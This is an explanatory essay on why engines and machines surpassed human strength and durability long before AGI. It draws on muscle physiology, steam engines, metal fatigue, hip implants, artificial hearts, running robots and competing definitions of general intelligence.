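# Why machines surpassed human strength and durability first, and why artificial general intelligence has not clearly followed

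## What strength, durability and general intelligence mean

Engines, presses and vehicles have exceeded the force and endurance of the human body for about three centuries. Machines increasingly do the work of human minds too. Researchers have tried since the 1950s to build a machine with the full range of human thought, now called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and in late 2026 they still disagree about whether anyone has succeeded. Why strength and durability came first, and why general intelligence has not clearly followed, depends a good deal on what these terms mean. General intelligence is harder to define than strength, and some of the apparent gap may come from how people set up the comparison.

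### Strength, power and durability

Strength is the greatest force a body or machine can exert. Its unit is the newton, the force that accelerates one kilogram by one metre per second every second. The Earth pulls on each kilogram with about 9.8 newtons, so a person who can just hold a 50-kilogram sack off the ground exerts about 490 newtons.

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a body or machine does work. Work is force multiplied by distance, so power is P = Fd/t, where F is the force, d the distance and t the time. Raising the sack by one metre takes about 490 watts if done in one second and 49 if done in ten. Power differs from strength, although everyday speech treats them as the same. A person of ordinary strength can lift a car with a jack, which multiplies the force but adds no power, so the car rises slowly.

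Durability is how long a body or machine works before it fails. Engineers measure it in hours or in load cycles, where one cycle is a single loading and unloading, such as a footstep or a piston stroke. Measuring durability takes slightly more care than measuring force, because testers must first decide what counts as failure and whether repair is allowed. Living tissue partly repairs itself, while a worn bearing stays worn until a mechanic replaces it, so the rule about repair can determine whether a body or a machine ranks as more durable.

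None of these measurements requires a theory of how the thing being tested works. We can measure how much weight an arm can hold without understanding muscle, and a spring balance gives the same reading for the same force whether an arm, a steam winch or a hydraulic cylinder is pulling. The newton depends on Newtonian mechanics, but nobody in this debate disputes that theory, and it applies equally to flesh and steel. A press that exerts a million newtons is strong however it produces that force, and it would be odd to object that it was not really pushing.

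### Artificial general intelligence

The goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) is older than the term. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who described systems that would rival the human brain and could be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg independently coined the same term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's description of AGI emphasized learning to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created. So from early on the term covered both doing a wide range of work and learning new things, and later definitions have separated the two.

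The plainest definition of AGI, and the one used below unless otherwise noted, is one artificial system that can do about any cognitive task a person can do. Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company Google DeepMind, has defined AGI in nearly these words. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact definition, under which an AGI matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides cognition into ten abilities, following a theory that psychologists drew from a century of human test results, and gives each ability a tenth of the total score. Because the weights are equal, a system can't make up for a missing ability by doing very well on others. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately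 leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not its sensors or actuators (parts that turn energy into movement, such as muscles or electric motors).

OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Taken literally, this includes physical work such as bricklaying and nursing as well as cognitive tasks, but it excludes any ability that nobody pays for. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), who collect and criticise rival definitions in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object that no one could ever finish assessing a system against this one, because the list of tasks to check keeps growing.

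In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, instead of how well it performs. His measure allows for what the system's designers built in, how much practice it has had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. He makes these allowances because a developer can make a system skilled at a known task by writing the solution into the program, or by supplying so much training data that almost nothing in the task remains unfamiliar. His example is OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, which trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of the public being able to play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win. The program had also learned only a reduced version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100.

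The same system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Imagine a program that does the paid work of accountants, lawyers and programmers better than they do, but needs a million practice rounds to learn an unfamiliar board game. It might meet a definition based on valuable work but would fail Chollet's. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested a real claim against several definitions: that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on psychological test profiles, efficient learning and graded levels of capability did not, and the claim could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using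 sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results carry limited weight and may be out of date. Even if some of them are wrong, the definitions measure different quantities, so more evidence about what a system can do will not by itself make them agree.

Unlike strength, AGI has no generally accepted empirical test. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, acknowledges this in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The computer engineer Steve Wozniak suggested testing whether a machine could make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the AI researcher Nils Nilsson suggested testing whether it could do the jobs people are paid for. Others would give it intelligence tests designed for humans.

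Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, explains that no test of this kind could settle the matter because success does not reveal the method behind it. His example is a chequered board of 64 squares with two opposite corners, which have the same colour, removed. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. A person might notice that each domino must cover one square of each colour, while the board now has 32 of one colour and 30 of the other. Both correctly answer no, but the person's insight also settles larger boards at once, while the computer has to begin again. The word "general" is supposed to mark this difference between the solvers, which the answer alone does not show.

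By contrast, Burnell and colleagues would judge a system by what it accomplishes, whatever mechanism it uses. They would compare it with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. They would use many varied tasks and keep them secret to guard against tricks that work on only one test. This makes a narrow solution less likely to pass but cannot exclude one. They also report large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention and social understanding.

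In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. According to the AGI Society, neither tied the claim to a definition. Other researchers, including Joscha Bach, deny that AGI has arrived. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports Bach's argument that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet.

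### Descartes on reason, Turing on the aeroplane

The contrast between doing one thing well and being able to do anything is much older than computers. In part V of *Discourse on the method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines that looked like humans and copied their actions as closely as possible. He thought two tests would still expose them, one of which was conversation. A machine might cry out when someone touched it in a certain place, but it could not arrange words to suit whatever people said in its presence, as even the dullest person can.

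Descartes's other test was range of action. He allowed that such machines might do many things as well as people or better, but thought they would certainly fail at others. He called reason a "universal instrument", available on every occasion, whereas a machine's organs need a particular arrangement for each action. A machine would therefore need an enormous variety of organs to cope with everything that happens in a life, and he judged it "morally impossible" that any machine could contain enough of them. At the time, this meant impossible for all practical purposes rather than self-contradictory.

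Descartes accepted that a clock made of wheels and weights measures time more exactly than people can, but he did not think this gave it a mind. He also did not think that animals had reason because they outdo people at certain actions. If doing better proved reason, he argued, they would have more of it than people and would surpass them in everything, but the same animals show no ability at all in many other actions. Although he accepted that machines could outdo people at particular tasks, he did not suppose that human engineers had matched the body as a whole, which he regarded as a machine made by God and incomparably better arranged than any human invention.

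By 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing could treat the physical contest between people and machines as irrelevant to whether machines can think. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed replacing that question with an "imitation game", in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to work out which is which. Typing separates a person's physical capacities fairly sharply from their intellectual ones. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The players may boast of their strength, but the interrogator cannot ask them to demonstrate it.

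In the same paper, Turing in effect answered the argument about organs, although he did not present this as a reply. With a suitable program and enough storage and speed, a digital computer can mimic any machine that jumps between distinct states, so engineers do not have to build a new device for each kind of calculation. Descartes had assumed that a new action needs a new arrangement of parts, and in a computer a new program provides that arrangement.

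A universal computer is still some way from AGI. Turing noted that somebody must program it afresh for each machine it is to mimic, and it does not come with the programs that would let it cope with the occurrences of life. It can switch from playing chess to calculating wages without being generally intelligent. An excavator lacks even this flexibility, because new software can change where and how it digs but cannot turn its bucket into a hand.

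### Specialised and general machines

Excavators and chess programs are specialised machines, which engineers build for a narrow range of tasks. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the best chess player in the world, in 1997, but Chollet observes that neither the program nor the knowledge of how to build it carried over to anything except similar board games. A machine's skill at a task is separate from the range of tasks it can do. Musser gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow.

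This raises an objection to the claim that machines surpassed the human body long ago but have not clearly surpassed the human mind. The claim compares specialised machines on the physical side with a general one on the cognitive side. The cognitive equivalent of an excavator is a chess program, and both outperform humans at their tasks. A physical equivalent of AGI would have to do whatever a human body can, including digging a trench, threading a needle, climbing a wet ladder and carrying a sleeping child upstairs, all with the same limbs. Excavators are no evidence that such a machine exists. If it does not, machines have not surpassed the body in the sense in which people ask whether they have surpassed the mind, and there is much less of a difference to explain.

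Chollet's treatment of physical fitness gives the objection some support. He notes that fitness does not reduce to a single factor such as muscle mass, so measuring it properly would require a battery of different trials, such as a sprint, a marathon, swimming and throwing a ball. He would expect people who did well in one trial to do fairly well in the others, as with intelligence tests. On this view, strength corresponds to one score in the battery, and the bodily counterpart of general intelligence is the versatility behind all the scores. Chollet deliberately caricatures human bodies as having evolved for running on the savanna, and notes that they can also climb Everest, swim across lakes and play basketball.

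Even that versatility has limits, since the human body is not adapted to the deep ocean or the surface of Venus, and Chollet thinks human cognition is limited in the same way. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful sense. They argue that the champion Magnus Carlsen looks good at chess only because other people are so bad at it. Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This dispute matters less than it may seem for comparing bodies with minds, because the benchmark for both can be what people do, however wide or narrow that is.

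A better defense of the original comparison is that force, unlike skill at chess, is part of a great many tasks. The same engine can drive a pump, a saw or a loom, so a machine that surpassed human muscle was useful almost everywhere that people pushed, pulled or lifted. But arithmetic is also part of many tasks, and electronic computers were faster at it than any person decades before anyone wrote of AGI. Even so, the objection to the comparison does not explain why engines outworked muscles some two centuries before electronic computers outpaced people at arithmetic.

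## Engineering measurements of strength and durability

Engines outworked muscles so early mainly because force and power are easy to increase. Engineers can get more force from a wider piston, and more power by burning fuel faster or adding a second engine. Muscle leaves much less room for such increases, because a given cross-section produces about the same force in a mouse as in an elephant. Machines have a less clear advantage in durability. Their parts can outlast any joint in the body when people choose the working conditions and maintain the parts, but they do much worse when surgeons implant them to replace a body part.

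### Muscle and the hydraulic cylinder

The force of a muscle depends mostly on its cross-sectional area, measured at right angles to its fibres. Physiologists call the force per unit of this area specific tension. Rospars and Meyer-Vernet (2016), in *Force per cross-sectional area from molecules to muscles*, collected 329 measurements from about 150 species, ranging from bacteria to elephants. They found no overall trend with body mass across 19 orders of magnitude. Vertebrate muscles usually reach about 20 to 30 newtons per square centimetre.

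The likely reason is chemical. Muscle contains proteins that pull by changing shape. Each pull uses one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, which supplies about 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules and moves the protein about 6 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Dividing the energy by the distance gives a force of about 8 × 10⁻¹² newtons. The protein is also about 6 nanometres across, so the force per unit area is roughly 20 newtons per square centimetre. By the same reasoning, Rospars and Meyer-Vernet put the maximum for such a protein at about 80 newtons per square centimetre, because a harder pull would break the weak bonds that hold it in shape. Crab claws reach 50 to 100, probably because their longer filaments let more of these proteins pull side by side.

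Human leg muscle produces about 30 newtons per square centimetre, which is within the usual range for vertebrates, though at the top of it. Maden-Wilkinson, Balshaw and colleagues (2019), in *What makes long-term resistance-trained individuals so strong?*, scanned the thighs of 52 untrained young men and measured how hard they could push against an ankle strap. The muscles at the front of the thigh produced 33 newtons per square centimetre on average. Such measurements are scarce and depend on the method. According to *Musculotendon Parameters in Lower Limb Models*, researchers who simulate human legs have used values of 25 and 37, and the lower value is based partly on an experiment with cats.

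A hydraulic cylinder is a tube in which oil under pressure pushes a piston. At 21 megapascals, a common pressure in industrial machinery, the oil exerts 2,100 newtons on every square centimetre, which is 70 times the figure of 30 for muscle. The ratio would be 105 if the true figure for muscle were 20 and 58 if it were 36, so the oil exerts far more force per unit area in either case. A piston 10 centimetres across, with an area of about 79 square centimetres, pushes with 165,000 newtons. The untrained men's thigh muscles had about twice that cross-section and pulled on the tendon with 5,600 newtons.

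This comparison makes the cylinder look somewhat better than it is, because a muscle contains its own motors, whereas the cylinder needs a separate, often bulky, pump to pressurise its oil. The separate pump matters a good deal for a walking robot, but hardly at all for a press bolted to a factory floor.

### Levers, gears and pressure

Even a weak actuator can produce a large force through a suitable mechanism. On a lever, two forces balance when F₁d₁ = F₂d₂, where each d is a force's distance from the pivot. A person who pushes with 300 newtons two metres from the pivot can therefore hold up a 6,000-newton load at 10 centimetres. Gears can multiply torque (turning force) in the same way. When a wheel with 10 teeth drives one with 100, the second turns with ten times the torque at a tenth of the speed.

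Hydraulic systems multiply force because a fluid at rest transmits pressure equally in all directions. If someone presses with 300 newtons on a piston of one square centimetre, a connected piston of 100 square centimetres pushes with 30,000 newtons but moves only a hundredth as far. The pistons add no energy, and friction always wastes some.

The body's levers mostly reduce the force of its muscles instead of multiplying it. In the men tested by Maden-Wilkinson and colleagues, the tendon below the kneecap pulled only about 4 centimetres from the joint's pivot. Their average torque of 245 newton-metres would produce roughly 600 newtons at an ankle 40 centimetres from the pivot, about a ninth of the force in the tendon. In exchange, the foot moves much further and faster than the muscle shortens, which is useful for running and kicking but not for lifting heavy loads.

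Long before engines existed, people used levers and pulleys to exert more force than their bodies could alone. By force alone, then, machines surpassed the human body in antiquity. But muscles still supplied the work, and doing it faster required more power.

### Power from fuel

A labourer can sustain about 75 watts of mechanical work through a working day, although most people can produce more for a few minutes. A 100-kilowatt engine, about the size of one in a family car, delivers as much power as about 1,300 labourers, who could not all fit around one shaft. Matching an engine that runs day and night would take three shifts, or about 4,000 people.

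Fuel's advantage over food comes more from how fast a machine can use it than from how much energy it contains. Body fat stores nearly as much energy per kilogram as petrol, but the lungs and heart limit how quickly a person can burn it, and the body needs much of the energy just to stay alive. Over eight hours, the labourer does about 2.2 million joules of work. A litre of petrol releases about 34 million joules. An engine that turns a quarter of this into motion does about four days of the labourer's work, and the car engine can burn the litre in a couple of minutes.

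Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712, near Dudley Castle in England, raised about 45 litres of water 47 metres out of a mine twelve times a minute. Each lift took about 20,700 joules, so the engine's useful output was about 4,100 watts, equivalent to that of some 55 labourers.

The engine achieved this with less force per square centimetre than muscle. Steam filled the cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and the atmosphere pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure is only about 10 newtons per square centimetre, a third of the figure for human muscle, but the piston made up for this with its size. It was about 53 centimetres across, with an area of some 2,200 square centimetres. The first successful steam engine therefore only needed to be big, without a better material or a higher pressure than muscle. It could be this big because it stood on a foundation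 and did not have to carry itself.

Animals cannot grow in the same way, because their weight increases faster than their strength. If an animal doubles in every dimension, its muscles have four times the cross-section and about four times the force, but its body weighs eight times as much. An engine house can bear the weight of a larger engine, so engineers built larger cylinders. In 1781, Boulton and Watt supplied the Coalbrookdale ironworks with a cylinder 170 centimetres across, which had ten times the piston area of the Dudley engine. Engineers also built more engines, with 104 of Newcomen's type by 1733 and eventually more than 2,000. Most were built before there was an adequate theory of heat engines.

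James Watt's main improvement was to condense the steam in a separate vessel, which kept the cylinder hot and roughly doubled the work obtained from each ton of coal. His first commercial engines, from 1776, were also mainly for pumping, but he soon built engines that could turn a wheel. Whitbread's brewery in London installed one of the earliest of these in 1785. It produced about 35 horsepower (26 kilowatts), or about as much power as 350 labourers.

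Watt adopted the horsepower to tell customers how many horses an engine could replace. By the usual account, he reckoned that a mill horse pulled with a force of 180 pounds while walking a circle of 12-foot radius 144 times an hour. This works out at about 32,600 foot-pounds a minute, which he rounded up to 33,000. In modern units it is 746 watts, or about the output of ten labourers. A brewer or mine owner could use an engine's horsepower and the price of coal to decide whether to buy it.

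### Metal fatigue and bearing life

Durability was a harder problem for engineers, because a part can fail under a load it has already carried millions of times. In metal fatigue, repeated loading starts a tiny crack, often at a scratch, a sharp corner or an impurity, and each further cycle may lengthen it slightly. Eventually the remaining metal is too thin to carry the load and the part breaks, sometimes with no visible warning.

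To predict when repeated loading will break a part, engineers load identical samples repeatedly, using a different stress (force per unit of area) for each group, and count the cycles until each sample breaks. They then plot the stress S against the number of cycles N. On logarithmic scales, much of this S–N curve is close to a straight line, as O. H. Basquin described in 1910, so N = A/Sᵐ, where A and m depend on the material and the part. If m is 10, a plausible value for smooth steel, halving the stress multiplies the life by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. Making a part from slightly thicker metal can therefore make it last much longer. For many steels, the curve nearly levels off at a certain stress, and engineers treat stresses below that level as safe for practical purposes. Aluminium alloys generally have no such level.

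Ball bearings, which let a shaft turn on rolling steel balls, follow a similar rule. Their rated life in millions of revolutions is L₁₀ = (C/P)³, where P is the load on the bearing and C is the load that gives a rated life of one million revolutions. The subscript 10 means that about 10 percent of identical bearings will fail from fatigue before reaching this life.

If a bearing has C = 20 kilonewtons and carries a load of 2 kilonewtons, the ratio is 10 and its rated life is 1,000 million revolutions. At 1,500 revolutions a minute, it would reach this after about 11,000 hours, or 15 months of continuous running. Halving the load would multiply the life by eight, to about ten years. These figures assume that the bearing is properly fitted and kept clean and greased, because grit or rust can ruin it far sooner.

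A leg that takes 5,000 steps a day (10,000 on a pedometer, which counts both legs) is loaded about 128 million times in 70 years. The bearing completes that many revolutions in two months. A step and a revolution are not equivalent, since a step may load the hip with several times the body's weight and the bearing's load is steady. Still, the bearing clearly lasts for more cycles, although it runs for only a little over one year, while the joint lasts 70 years without being removed for greasing.

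### Self-repair and maintenance

The leg lasts so long partly because its bone repairs itself. Bone collects tiny cracks as metal does, but some of its cells dissolve damaged patches and others fill them with new bone. An S–N curve measured on dead bone would therefore underestimate how long living bone lasts, provided the cracks grow slowly enough for the repairs to keep up.

Tissue can also strengthen with use, whereas a piston does not grow wider when it is worked hard. Maden-Wilkinson and colleagues compared their untrained men with 16 others who had done heavy leg exercises for about four years. The trained men's knees could exert 60 percent more torque. Almost all of this difference was associated with larger muscles, since their force per square centimetre was only 8 percent higher. Training seems to add more muscle of about the same quality, so it doesn't remove the limit on specific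 tension. The difference may overstate the effect of training, because the researchers did not follow the same men over time. The trained men were taller on average, and six of them were national-level rugby players who may have been strong to begin with.

Machines depend on people for repair, but people can keep repairing them for as long as they have spare parts. Whitbread's engine ran for 102 years, longer than any person's working life. The body repairs itself, but less completely. The cartilage that lines joints heals poorly, and hardly anyone lives past 115, however well they look after themselves. Without outside help, a body that has food outlasts most hard-working machines, but a machine that mechanics keep repairing can outlast the body, although few of its original parts may remain after a century.

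### Replacement hips

In most comparisons of this kind, the machine works in conditions that suit it. A joint implant has to work inside the body, where it sits in warm, salty fluid and nobody can oil it. Replacing a worn part requires another operation.

*How long does a hip replacement last?* (Evans et al., 2019) combined records of 215,676 hip replacements from the national registries of Australia and Finland. About 89 percent of the implants lasted 15 years, 70 percent lasted 20 and 58 percent lasted 25, though the figures for 20 and 25 years came only from Finland. These are estimates of how many implants would still be in place if no patient had died. Published reports from individual hospitals and surgeons put the 25-year figure higher, at 78 percent. Evans and colleagues trust the registry figures more because registries aim to include every operation, whereas surgeons are more likely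 to publish good results.

At 5,000 loadings a day, an implant that lasts 25 years is loaded about 46 million times, compared with 128 million for the natural leg and 1,000 million for the ball bearing. Engineers can make bearings that last longer than the implant, but not yet ones that do so reliably inside a hip. Implants fail through infection, loosening, dislocation and bone fracture as well as wear, and a factory bearing faces few of these problems.

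The 25-year survival figures come from implants fitted at least 25 years ago. Patients today can probably expect better results, because about 95 percent of implants lasted 15 years for four combinations of parts still in common use when Evans and colleagues wrote. But the survival figures overstate how well implants work, because an implant counts as a failure only if surgeons operate again. Between 7 and 23 percent of patients who have had no second operation still have moderate or severe long-term pain.

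British patients typically have a hip replaced in their late sixties, usually because of osteoarthritis, in which the joint's cartilage breaks down. By then the original joint has lasted longer than the implant probably will, but it has failed and the body cannot repair it, so a steel or ceramic part is the better option. A second replacement tends to do worse than the first. *How long do revised and multiply revised hip replacements last?* (Deere, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) describes these repeat operations as costly and often complex, with poorer outcomes.

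### Artificial hearts

A heart that beats 70 times a minute beats about 37 million times a year and 2.6 billion times in 70 years. Industrial pumps can move far more blood-like fluid than a heart can, and they easily exceed its power. Surgeons first implanted a complete artificial heart in a person in 1969, but no device has come close to replacing a natural heart for a normal lifetime.

Surgeons have implanted the SynCardia, an artificial heart powered by compressed air through tubes in the skin, in more than 2,100 patients. *The Total Artificial Heart* (Masarone, Gravino and colleagues, 2025) cites a combined analysis of 299 of them, in which 63 percent were alive after six months and 42 percent after a year. At a single hospital with 196 patients, one-year survival was 34 percent. The device malfunctioned in about a fifth of cases.

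These numbers reflect the patients' condition as well as the machine. Recipients were already close to death, and doctors mostly use the artificial heart to keep them alive until a donor heart arrives. In the main trial, 79 percent of patients with the device survived to a transplant, compared with 46 percent of those without it. A donated heart is a fairer comparison than a healthy person's own, because it also goes into someone with severe heart failure. *Why Total Artificial Hearts Fail* (Fuchs and Kadio, 2026) gives one-year survival after a transplant as 85 to 90 percent. Fuchs and Kadio warn against comparing the groups directly, since patients who receive artificial hearts are often sicker, but the gap in survival is large.

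Fuchs and Kadio attribute much of the trouble to how machines affect blood. Flowing blood exerts drag, or shear, on the surfaces it passes. In large healthy arteries the shear is 14 to 36 dynes per square centimetre (a dyne is a hundred-thousandth of a newton), but a pump with mechanical valves can raise it to 100 to 500. High shear can unfold a protein that blood needs for clotting, and an enzyme then cuts it up, so patients bleed. The artificial surfaces also encourage clots, which can cause strokes. The drugs doctors prescribe against the clots make the bleeding worse.

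Besides pumping, the heart also adjusts its output from beat to beat and releases a hormone that helps regulate salt and water. Fuchs and Kadio argue that replacing only the pumping leaves these functions missing. Engineers have restored some of them. The Aeson, an artificial heart with sensors and surfaces of treated cow tissue, varies its output with the amount of blood returning to it. In its first ten patients, over a total of 2,087 days, researchers found no damage to the clotting protein. The sample is small, and the improvement came partly from using animal tissue.

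The best long-term results come from the HeartMate 3, which helps the left side of the natural heart pump blood instead of replacing the heart. Magnets hold its spinning rotor clear of the housing, so it has no contact bearings to wear out. *Contemporary Mechanical Support Devices for Temporary and Long-Term Applications* describes a large trial in which clots formed in 1.4 percent of these pumps, compared with 13.2 percent of an earlier model.

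Karaca, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Durable Mechanical Circulatory Support with HeartMate 3*, followed 215 patients with this heart pump at one hospital. They estimated that 64 percent would survive five years on the pump, leaving aside those who received transplants. The longest-supported patient had used it for almost ten years, but half had used it for less than 20 months, so the five-year estimate depends on a minority of the patients. No clots formed inside the pump, and only seven patients had a mechanical failure, a category that includes blockage of the tube leading from the pump. But 58 patients died while using it, and 45 developed an infection around the power cable, which passes through the skin.

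Engineers have tried to eliminate the cable. The AbioCor, a complete artificial heart that US regulators approved in 2006, received power through unbroken skin. According to Masarone and colleagues, it later left the market because of complications including clots and strokes.

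## Running robots compared with animals and people

Engineers can choose every part of a running robot, and many of the available parts are as good as an animal's or better. Yet in 2024 robots still ran less well than animals. Two-legged robots have since become faster than the best human runners on prepared courses, but they rely on help that human runners don't get, and nobody has shown that they can match animals on rough ground or after an injury.

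### Range, agility and robustness

In *Why animals can outrun robots*, Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024) asked whether animals run better because they have better parts. They counted anything that moves on legs as a runner, from cockroaches to cheetahs, and first compared whole runners on three measures. Range is how far a runner can go by itself in a given environment. Agility includes speed, jumping and turning. Robustness is how well a runner keeps its range and agility when its body or surroundings change.

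Ranger, the robot with the longest range, walked 65 kilometres in 31 hours on one battery charge. It used half as much energy per unit of weight and distance as a walking human. But it walked on a smooth track, and a small rock could have tripped it. Exceptional athletes run hundreds of kilometres over several days, partly on rough ground, if they can eat on the way.

In 2024, robots approached the speed of animals of similar size on even ground but fell further behind on loose or uneven ground. Animals also turned faster and recovered better from a shove. The difference in robustness was larger still. A rhinoceros beetle can carry 30 times its own weight without tiring, and many lizards and insects can shed a tail or a leg to distract a predator and keep going without it. A heavy load or a damaged leg sharply reduced what a robot could do.

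These judgements are mostly qualitative. Burden explains in *Why can animals outrun robots?*, a commentary on the paper, that the team had first planned a data sheet scoring individual robots and animals. They gave this up partly because existing measures of agility and robustness seemed inadequate, and partly because they didn't want to embarrass colleagues whose robots would score badly. The paper's chart of whole runners therefore shows only rough positions. The overall ranking did not come from a controlled contest, though few roboticists would have disputed it in 2024.

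### Animal parts and engineered parts

To look for the cause, Burden and colleagues divided each runner into a power supply, a frame, actuators, sensors and a control system. For each subsystem, they chose measures that depend little on body size, such as power per kilogram, and collected published values for animals and machines. They left out technologies that no existing runner uses, such as nuclear reactors for power and spider silk for legs.

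The researchers say they could not do a true meta-analysis, which combines many results into a weighted average, because they found no principled way to choose the weights for such different organisms and machines. It is hard to say how much a beetle should count against a horse, or a petrol engine against a battery. They instead compared representative examples informally, so their ratios are rough estimates and might change with other examples.

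Animals' clearest advantage is in stored energy. For each kilogram of fuel, metabolism delivers more than twice as much useful energy as a combustion engine and about 50 times as much as a battery. One reason is that cells convert about 70 percent of the energy in fat into ATP, while an engine converts about 25 percent of the energy in petrol into movement.

These percentages describe different stages of the process, however. Muscle must also turn the ATP into movement, which it does at about 30 percent efficiency by Burden and colleagues' figures. Together the two steps are about 21 percent efficient, which would eliminate fat's advantage over petrol, at least before counting the energy the engine loses in driving the legs. An electric motor can be more than 90 percent efficient, so fat's advantage over a battery would also shrink, but only to about 17 times.

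Batteries deliver more power per unit of mass than either metabolism or engines. Filling a petrol tank supplies energy at least ten times as fast as charging a battery or digesting food. The rate of refuelling limits people who run every day for 100 days to about 40 kilometres a day.

As a frame material, carbon fibre is 3 to 5 times as stiff for its weight as bone, insect cuticle, aluminium or steel, and about ten times as strong. A carbon-fibre leg could therefore carry a heavier body, or survive a sharper turn, than a bone of the same mass. These measures do not capture bone's fine internal structure, which is remarkably good at stopping cracks.

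A runner has to carry its actuators, so force or power per kilogram matters more than force per unit of cross-section. Muscle produces 2 to 5 times as much torque per kilogram as an electric motor that turns a joint directly. In robots the size of vertebrates, engineers can close this gap with suitable gears and springs. Motors also produce at least ten times as much peak power per kilogram as muscle.

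Eyes and electronic light sensors can both detect single photons, and engineered strain gauges can detect much smaller deformations than any living sensor. Animals compensate by having many more sensors. A person has about 200,000 touch receptors and another 50,000 that detect stretching, whereas a robot usually has a handful. If one of the person's receptors fails, many others remain.

A signal takes at least 1,000 times longer to travel along a nerve than along an Ethernet cable, even after adjusting for the extra time that larger runners have between steps. Brains have far more neurons and connections than the artificial networks that Burden and colleagues used for comparison. But running may not need many of them, since some parasitic wasps can fly, feed and find hosts with fewer than 400 neurons. Burden cautions that these artificial networks imitate the pulses of nerve cells, while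 ordinary processors can control robots. He knew of no rigorous comparison between a transistor and a neuron.

Engineered parts therefore matched or exceeded living ones on most measures, but animals had some advantage in every subsystem except the frame. They store more energy, get more torque without special gearing, and have more sensors and larger neural networks.

### The argument from integration

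Burden and colleagues doubt that these exceptions explain most of the gap. They imagine a cyborg with the best part of each kind, including a metabolism that burns fat, carbon-fibre bones, muscles, sensors throughout the body and fast electronic cables. They then ask whether roboticists could make it run as well as an animal in a computer simulation where its frame never breaks, its joints produce any torque required, and its controller has perfect information and almost unlimited computing power. They suspect that it still would not come close to the agility or robustness of real animals. If so, better parts would not be enough, and they conclude by elimination that the main problem is that engineers do not know how to combine and control good parts.

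They describe four obstacles to this integration. One is that there is no good general measure of agility or robustness, which makes it hard to improve a design in the usual way, by measuring it, changing it and measuring again. Another is that improving one part can make another perform worse. A larger battery, for example, lets a robot run for longer, but the extra weight puts more load on its motors and makes it slower to turn.

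Parts can also behave together in ways that none of them does alone, which is called emergence. For example, a spring between a geared motor and a joint lets the joint yield when something hits it and apply a well-controlled force, both of which a rigid connection does badly. Emergence may help or harm a design, and engineers often find out which only by putting the parts together.

The remaining obstacle is the number of possible designs. A robot with only 20 features and ten options for each would have 10²⁰ possible combinations. A computer that simulated a million designs every second would need about three million years to try them all, and each design would also need a suitable way of moving. Burden and colleagues therefore recommend working on small groups of parts, such as the sprung joint, where engineers can study trade-offs and emergence before they build a whole robot.

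The obstacles are real, but the argument that integration explains most of the gap is weaker than the measurements behind it. Nobody has carried out the cyborg experiment, so its result is a guess by experts about what other experts could achieve. The guess also depends on when it is made, because people keep finding better ways to control simulated bodies.

Elimination also works only if the list of alternatives is complete. Burden accepts that the chosen measures of parts do not predict how well whole runners perform, and concludes that engineers need metrics for integration. But the same fact could mean that animal parts are better in ways nobody measured, such as bone's resistance to cracks or muscle's ability to fit into almost any space in the body.

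Burden and colleagues use "integration" to include much of what most people would call skill, too. They assessed control by signal speed and network size, not by what the controller does with them, so their method counts poor software on excellent hardware as a fault of integration. This affects how quickly the gap might close, because a team can improve a robot's software without rebuilding its body, and can copy the improved software to every other robot of the same model.

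Burden allows one clear exception to the argument, which is that the energy in fat does explain why animals go further when a runner can't refuel. That advantage disappears if there are petrol stations or electrical sockets along the route. The comparison is fairly good evidence that no single inferior part was holding robots back, but it doesn't establish how much of the remaining gap was due to integration.

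### The Beijing races

In April 2025, Beijing held a half-marathon for humanoid robots. The winner, Tiangong, finished in 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds, and people steered every robot by remote control. On the day of the race, Fortune's *China's first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) reported four finishers among 21 robots. Caras y Caretas' *Sorprendente* (2026) gives six out of 20, the usual figure in later accounts.

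The winning time in Beijing's 2026 robot half-marathon was 50 minutes 26 seconds. The winner was Lightning, a robot made by the phone company Honor, according to The Straits Times' *China's humanoid robot race showcases robotics strides* (2026). It averaged 7.0 metres per second, compared with 2.2 for the 2025 winner and 6.1 for Jacob Kiplimo when he set the human record of 57 minutes 20 seconds in March 2026. ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026) gives the human record as 56 minutes 42 seconds, which Lightning also beat.

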